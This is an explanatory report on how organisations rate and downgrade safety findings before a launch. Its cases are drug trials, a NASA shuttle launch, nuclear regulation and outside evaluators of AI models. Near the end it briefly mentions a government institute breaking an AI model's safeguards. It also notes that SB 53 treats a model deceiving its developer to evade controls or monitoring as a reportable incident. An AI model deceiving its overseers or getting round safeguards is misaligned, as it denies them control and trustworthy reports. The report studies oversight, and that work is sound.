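The FDA tried to deal with this problem when it reviewed rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug made by GSK, the maker of Paxil. An analysis of short trials had suggested that the drug caused heart attacks. A longer trial, RECORD, had not confirmed this, but its doctors and patients knew who was taking the drug, and reviewers feared it had missed some events. The FDA required GSK to commission a new assessment, which the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried out.

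*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes how Duke avoided relying on the original list of events. A computer program and Duke's staff searched the trial's records and found 2,911 possible deaths, heart attacks and strokes. After Duke removed duplicates and false leads, its doctors judged the remaining 2,210 using documents that did not show which drug the patient had taken.

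| Outcome | Original committee | Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes | 131 | 184 |
| Patients with a heart attack | 120 | 128 |
| Patients with a stroke | 109 | 113 |
| Hazard ratio for any of these on rosiglitazone | 0.93 | 0.95 |

A hazard ratio of 1 would mean the drug made no difference. Duke counted 53 more deaths in the first row, 28 among patients on rosiglitazone and 25 among patients on the other drugs, so the comparison barely changed. GSK was still Duke's client, but the agreement is good evidence that the original committee had not biased the result.

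It is weaker evidence that the drug was safe. The confidence interval for heart attacks alone ran from a 20 per cent reduction to a 59 per cent increase. When Duke's doctors applied newer definitions, they also thought they had enough information to judge only 45.5 per cent of the deaths, and their independence could not make up for records that nobody had kept.

Independent raters also disagree with each other. In *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)*, a group called TIMI reviewed 998 hospital stays, possibly for heart failure, that Duke had already judged. Duke had counted 692 of them as heart failure. TIMI rejected 102 of those and accepted 71 that Duke had rejected, for a new total of 661. The result for sitagliptin (another diabetes drug) against placebo was nearly identical under both sets of judgments.

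If TIMI had rechecked only the 692 cases that Duke counted, its total would have been 590, so independence does not remove the bias that comes from rechecking only the cases already counted.

### Two votes against a shuttle launch

The evidence on launch decisions comes from single cases, so we can see how an arrangement worked but not what would have happened without it. In June 2006, three years after foam destroyed Columbia, NASA met to decide whether to launch Discovery. Engineers were worried about the ice-frost ramps, 37 pieces of foam on the fuel tank weighing about a pound and a half each. NASA had rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", which according to Spaceflight Now meant an even chance of a catastrophic failure over 100 flights. That is about 1 in 145 per flight if the risk was the same each time.

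Connecticut Public (2006) reported that two of the about 20 senior officials who voted chose "no go". They were Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He disagreed with the rating, according to Spaceflight Now's *Shuttle launch date set despite safety objections* (2006), but NASA did not change it before the flight. Discovery became the first shuttle to fly with a system the agency formally classed as an "unacceptable risk".

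Griffin argued that the danger was to the shuttle, not its crew, who could wait in the space station for a rescue flight if foam damaged the heat shield. He also had a deadline, because NASA had to finish building the station and retire the shuttles by 2010.

O'Connor and Scolese wrote their objections by hand on the certificate that declared Discovery ready to fly. O'Connor's read, "I am no go based on loss of vehicle risk (ice frost ramps)," according to Satellite Today's *NASA Safety, Engineering Leaders Say Discovery Crew Will Be Safe* (2006). Both men added that they did not intend to appeal. In a joint statement, *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006), they said that the crew could return safely but that NASA should redesign the ramps before flying.

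Before Columbia's last flight, managers had given the foam problem a softer label by assigning the tank project an "action" with a due date that kept slipping. In 2006 Griffin in effect used a waiver instead. He accepted the risk, and the record included the high rating, his name, and the names of two people who opposed the launch.

The two officials were independent enough to keep the rating where it was, but not to hold the launch. Although they did not run the shuttle programme, they worked for the agency Griffin led, he could overrule them, and they knew about the deadline.

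It is not clear that NASA would have been safer if they had been able to stop the launch. Engineers had already tried redesigning the ramps, but Spaceflight Now reported that a large chunk of the new version blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old one shed only a little foam under similar conditions. A delay might have produced a better design or just a later flight with the same ramps.

After the launch, Malik reported in *Initial Scans Yield No Concerns for Shuttle Discovery* that the ramps appeared to have performed as expected. This is almost no evidence of who was right, since even with a risk of 1 in 145, the chance of a safe flight is above 99 per cent. O'Connor and Scolese may also have found it easier to object because everyone in the room remembered Columbia.

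#### Advice without a vote

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which later criticised NASA's handling of Starliner, is more independent of the agency's management. Congress set it up in 1968. It has no vote on a launch, and its members do not normally carry out detailed technical analysis.

An independent rater's distance from a program can also make it harder to learn what is going on there. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the panel wrote that open retaliation against anyone who raised a safety concern was "exceedingly unlikely" at NASA, and that it had neither seen nor heard evidence of any. Investigators later interviewed people about Starliner and heard about yelling in meetings. Both accounts could be accurate, because yelling is not the same as retaliation, and the panel also warned that subtler habits could erode safety. But someone who has been yelled at may well hesitate to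 give a high severity rating.

### The price of a stricter review

An independent reviewer with the power to block a launch will sometimes block a safe one. Requiring several people to approve a launch makes a dangerous launch less likely but a needless delay more likely. After the Challenger accident, the political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann analysed NASA's structure in terms of this trade-off.

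Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 20 per cent of unsafe products and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe ones. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently and all three must approve, the error rates are:

Unsafe products approved: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Safe products rejected: 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 27.1%

Now suppose that in half of cases the three reviewers are certain to agree, because they rely on the same test data or the same mistaken assumption. They then approve 20 per cent of unsafe products in that half and 0.8 per cent in the other half, which averages 10.4 per cent. The table compares these arrangements with a rule that needs only two approvals out of three.

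| Who must approve | Unsafe products approved | Safe products rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| All three, with independent mistakes | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| All three, with shared mistakes half the time | 10.4% | 18.6% |
| Any two of three, with independent mistakes | 10.4% | 2.8% |

In the last two rows, the reviewers let through the same fraction of unsafe products, but those who share mistakes reject nearly seven times as many safe ones. A company could therefore gain more by giving its reviewers separate evidence than by demanding that they all agree.

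Whether the strictest rule is worthwhile depends on how many products are unsafe and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 10 products out of 100 are unsafe, moving from one reviewer to three independent ones who must all agree stops about two more unsafe products and holds up about 15 more safe ones. That would be worthwhile for an airliner, but might not be for a cancer drug that hospitals can't get anywhere else, which is the situation the FDA's shortage team was worried about.

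In these figures a rejection is final, but a reviewer who rejects a safe product usually just delays it while somebody runs more tests. The figures also leave out any effect that adding colleagues has on how carefully each person works. If each reviewer expects the other two to catch any problem, all three may look less closely.

### Outside reviewers of AI models

Several outside organisations already test AI companies' models, but the companies have usually kept the final decision. The AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, broke GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards, but OpenAI still decided whether they were good enough for a launch.

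METR had unusually good access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It read an internal review of the report, results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the survey questions. This access let it object to the wording of the questions as well as the published totals. But it reviewed only the section on automated research, not those on chemical and biological weapons.

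A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information from METR's review or block its publication entirely, but Anthropic did neither. METR could have said so if Anthropic had redacted anything. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if it had never appeared. METR described the arrangement as a pilot and wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

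A veto can do harm even if a developer rarely uses it, because reviewers may soften a criticism to get the rest published. Nothing in METR's review suggests that METR did this. METR said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and it wrote two versions, one for the risk report as it stood in April and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. Besides the statement about the 16 participants, METR objected that Anthropic had asked its staff about "modest" improvements to the model's tools but left out that word when it reported the answers, which made the survey sound slightly more reassuring than it was.

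METR's review could not have affected the launch because it started on 6 March 2026, about a month after Anthropic released the model. METR shared its final versions with the company 52 days later, on 27 April. By comparison, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first announcement about the model. To finish before a launch, an outside review would need to start earlier, cover less, or delay the release.

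METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because it had evidence from outside the risk report, including its own tests. This is consistent with the calculation for three reviewers. An outsider who runs separate tests may find mistakes that one who reads only the developer's test results might repeat.

#### Could AI companies copy Gujarat?

A similar scheme for AI would have developers pay into a common fund, which would assign an evaluator to each model at random. The evaluator would run its own tests, set the severity ratings and publish them without needing the developer's permission. A second evaluator would recheck a random sample of findings, including some that the first had rated minor.

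Anthropic already does part of this, since its Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the reviewers when it requests an outside review. That takes the choice away from the managers who want to launch the model, but the trust is still part of Anthropic's own governance.

A random draw works best when there are many organisations to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. If only three or four organisations can test the most capable models, each will repeatedly assess the same developers and may want to stay on good terms with them. But adding evaluators would give more people access to unreleased models and to details of how to defeat their safeguards, which criminals would want.

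It is also hard to tell whether a severity rating is accurate. The Gujarat auditors earned a bonus for matching a second measurement, but there is no such measurement for how likely an AI model is to help cause a catastrophe. A fund could instead pay bonuses only for the parts of an evaluator's work that someone can check by repeating them, such as measuring how often a jailbreak succeeds.

Evaluators could also work inside the company, where they would see unfinished tests and hear arguments that never appear in a report. The usual objection is that they would start to think like the company's staff. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more encouraging, because the same audit firms reported more honestly once the factories no longer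 chose or paid them. But those auditors spent about a day at a factory three times a year, and an evaluator based at an AI company would be there every day.

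## Do fixed criteria, dissent procedures and published records help?

A company that rates its own findings can still make convenient downgrades harder by setting its criteria before anyone sees a test result, giving staff a formal way to object, and keeping records of what changed. The best evidence on setting criteria early comes from medical trials. The evidence on formal dissent consists mostly of staff surveys, and the idea of treating waivers as an early warning has been tested mainly in a simulation.

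### Naming the outcome before the trial

A trial can measure dozens of outcomes, and a useless drug may appear to improve one of them by chance. If it has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking significantly beneficial on any one outcome, it has a 40 per cent chance of doing so on at least one of 20 independent outcomes. Trial registration is meant to stop researchers from picking that outcome afterwards. Before the trial starts, they enter its main goal, the primary outcome, in a dated public register. A launch threshold that a company publishes before testing could work the same way.

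In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. The last row of the table is a tally from their list of trials.

| | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 on |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
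| The same, among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |

The last row shows that the share of successes fell steeply even without the trials that measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery. A drug can often change these more easily than it can prevent deaths. About half of the earlier trials measured them and few of the later ones did, so that difference might have explained the fall.

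Other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Since every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of these changes, and Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim.

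Registration probably explains part of the fall, though nobody can say how much. Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Depending on how many of these were also among the two outright successes, between 48 and 56 per cent of the later trials showed a significant benefit of some kind, which is close to the earlier 57 per cent.

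Registration did not stop researchers from switching outcomes. *COMPare*, by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 against their earlier protocols or register entries and found discrepancies in 58. Thirteen trials failed to report a primary outcome at all. Researchers added 365 outcomes without saying they were new, and declared only about 14 per cent of their additions.

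Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct if the researchers declared it, because researchers often have good reasons to make one. They wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require researchers to declare such changes. The registers and protocols let outsiders catch the switches, but the journals often did nothing about them.

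By the same standard, Anthropic's lower limit for its virus test would count as correct, because the company declared the change. Its staff survey had no preset limit to check against.

There is much less evidence for Microsoft's bug bar for security flaws, since no published study appears to have compared releases with and without one. Fixed criteria also don't guarantee consistent ratings. Wunder and colleagues found that people using the same scoring formula often disagree with their own earlier scores.

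### How FDA staff can fight a downgrade

Someone has to notice when a rating departs from the criteria, and that person may be junior to whoever changed it. FDA's *Process for Handling OSIS Non-Concurrence with Decision to Downgrade EIR Classification* (2020) sets out what staff can do when they think an inspection should have stayed in the official-action class. It covers inspections of laboratory safety studies and of studies that test whether two versions of a drug are absorbed similarly.

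The Office of Scientific Investigations makes the downgrade. Staff in a separate office, the Office of Study Integrity and Surveillance, can object as follows.

1. The first person who disagrees writes a memo giving the reasons, and notifies the reviewer handling the case. That reviewer must hold the case until the dispute is over.
2. The memo goes to the objector's superior, who records whether they agree. If they don't, the dispute ends and the downgrade stands.
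3. If they agree, the memo moves up the chain until it reaches the director of the objector's office, who can also end the dispute.
4. If that director agrees too, they meet the director of the investigations office, and the two jointly decide the final class.
5. The person who wrote the first memo files all the memos in the agency's case system.

The hold matters most, because it means that managers can't win the argument by finalising the case first. But a junior reviewer has to persuade a team leader, a division director and two office directors. If each of them had an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting a sound objection, the objection would succeed only 41 per cent of the time:

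0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%

The procedure has no rule for what happens if the two directors disagree. The FDA does not appear to have published how often staff use it or how often they win. The procedure also does not cover factory inspections, so it would not have helped an investigator whose findings at an Indian drug plant had been softened. The drug centre has more general procedures for scientific disputes, including review by a temporary panel.

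### Dissent at the nuclear regulator and NASA

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US nuclear plants, has published more about its dissent system. Its staff can file a "non-concurrence" against a document managers have not yet approved, or a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has already taken.

NRC (2014) reported that staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004 and that managers had decided 24 of them. It did not say how many of those decisions led to changes. Some objections succeed, at least in part. In NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), a panel upheld several criticisms of an inspection report on a nuclear plant, including that the inspectors had not made clear why they found some of the operator's actions acceptable.

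Surveys of people who had objected gave very different results. One survey covered the 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked at the agency. Nine responded, and all of them said management had heard their views. Seven said the process had added value to the final decision. The survey left out people who had quit, who may have had worse experiences.

Staff who had filed non-concurrences were much less happy, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Three quarters of those surveyed said they received poor performance reviews afterwards, a quarter thought they had been passed over for promotion, and only 32 per cent said their views had been fully considered. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and a poor review does not prove retaliation. But the agency's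 inspector general substantiated several of the claims about reviews.

Fear of retaliation can discourage people who have never filed a dissent from raising concerns. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, reports that only 68 per cent of NRC employees surveyed in 2015 said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Lochbaum was a critic of the agency at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, but the figure comes from the agency's own study.

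#### When the answer comes too late

Objections could also take too long to resolve. After an emergency generator exploded at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, the NRC let the owner keep the reactor running with only one emergency generator for longer than the licence allowed. The owner had asked for up to 62 days. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports that agency staff filed differing professional opinions against the approval. The NRC has historically aimed to settle such cases in 135 business days, or about six months. At that pace, a ruling would have come about four months after a 62-day permission ran out.

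The agency overhauled the system in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It now aims to settle differing professional opinions in 11 to 21 business days and non-concurrences in 11 to 15. Staff assigned to a dispute will work on nothing else until they finish, which should help them meet these deadlines. The agency will also screen each objection for safety significance and spend more effort on those that rank higher.

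That is a sensible use of limited time, but it creates a new severity rating. If an employee objects because managers have underrated a problem, a screener who shares the managers' view will also rate the objection low, and it will get a shorter review. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, said that many past objections were "not all that safety significant", which may be true, but the employees who filed them presumably disagreed.

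*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review for the NRC, found that throughout the system, people who filed objections worried mostly about whether the process worked, while those who ruled on them worried mostly about the time and effort it took. The review also compared other organisations. NASA let staff dissent anonymously, had an ombudsman, and separated technical authority from authority over a programme. But NASA and the FDA measured their dissent systems only through questions in safety culture surveys, so there are no figures on how often a dissent changed a decision.

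The number of objections would not show whether a dissent procedure helps because, as Harrison points out, it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. The NRC handles about ten or fewer objections a year among thousands of decisions, which could mean that staff resolve most disagreements informally or that they keep quiet.

### Are waivers an early warning?

Managers who keep good records can also look for trends in them. A growing number of waivers seems an obvious sign that an organisation is taking on too much risk. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues at MIT (2005) tested this idea in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, using a computer simulation of NASA. After the Columbia accident, NASA had set up an independent technical authority, a group of engineers whose power over safety decisions did not depend on the shuttle programme's managers.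 The team simulated how the authority might fare under budget cuts, launch pressure and complacency.

The simulation ran 200 times, with the authority's characteristics varied by up to 30 per cent. In more than three quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the others, it lost credibility, accidents became frequent, and overwhelmed safety staff issued many waivers so that the shuttles could keep flying.

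Waivers accumulated in the bad runs, but only once risk was already rising fast. The number of problems under investigation gave an earlier signal. As the backlog grew, investigators worked less thoroughly and their fixes got worse, which led to more problems. Dulac and colleagues warn that this count can be too low, because investigators may not hear about problems. They suggest using several measures together, including whether the authority can still recruit the best engineers.

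A simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, which in this case came from accident reports, interviews, books and Leveson's long experience with NASA. In the real history, however, NASA issued a waiver for Challenger's booster joint nearly three years before the accident, and that single waiver could have been an early warning to anyone who read it closely, even if the total number of waivers was not.

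Downgrading findings can make the counts of waivers and open investigations misleading. A finding that no longer breaks a requirement needs no waiver, and a closed finding is no longer under investigation. Both counts could therefore fall at an organisation that met its launch dates by lowering ratings, so it would need to count rating changes as well.

### Teaching people to notice a lucky escape

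A record of problems is useful only if people recognize the problems and report them. Dillon and Tinsley's earlier experiments showed that people tend to treat a near miss as a success. In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) tried to correct this with subtle prompts about accountability, the importance of the project and the need to avoid risk. In three studies, the prompts led business students and NASA managers and contractors to examine near misses more critically.

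*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* provides evidence from NASA's anomaly reports on uncrewed missions. Near misses were reported more often when the organisation put more emphasis on safety and when more was at stake. Projects with more emphasis on safety may have differed in other ways, but laboratory experiments found the same two effects.

These studies tested messages rather than a training course, and a message may become less effective once staff have heard it every week for a year. Even when managers notice a near miss, they can still classify it in a way that does not delay the next flight, as NASA's managers did with the foam strike of October 2002.

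### What the AI rules require

AI developers already have legal reasons to adopt some of these safeguards. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and places its main duties on large developers of the most capable models. Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

| Subject | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
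|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one and comply with it | Write one, give it to the EU's AI Office and put it into practice |
| Changes to the framework | Publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days | Log how and why it changed, with a date and version number |
| Incidents | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report serious incidents to the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
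| Staff who object | No retaliation against certain safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, and an anonymous internal channel | No retaliation against workers who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks |

SB 53 and the EU code both let the developer set the most important criteria. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, but does not set the threshold. The EU code is more demanding because it calls for measurable levels of risk and a margin of safety, but the developer chooses those too.

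A company must publish changes to its framework, but it may not have to publish anything if it reinterprets a sentence without rewriting it. OpenAI disclosed its reading of the safeguards rule for GPT-5.3-Codex in a system card, but had not changed the rule's wording. A company that relies on an unreasonable reading could still break its duty to comply with the framework, and a court might have to decide what the words meant.

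Whether an incident must be reported can also depend on how the developer classifies it. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its own developer can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. But the model must have used deception to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If reviewers decide the model was over-eager rather than deceptive, the developer has nothing to report under that part of the law.

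SB 53's whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking the law. A tester who thinks a finding should have been rated High instead of Medium might struggle to show either, unless the downgrade also broke the company's published framework.

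No penalty under either set of rules appears to have been made public. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum beside the revenue from a major model. His office would not say whether it was investigating the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can impose much larger fines, up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

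Neither set of rules requires a developer to publish changes to an individual finding's rating. A company could log every change to its framework, as the EU code requires, without disclosing that it lowered a finding from High to Medium the week before a launch.
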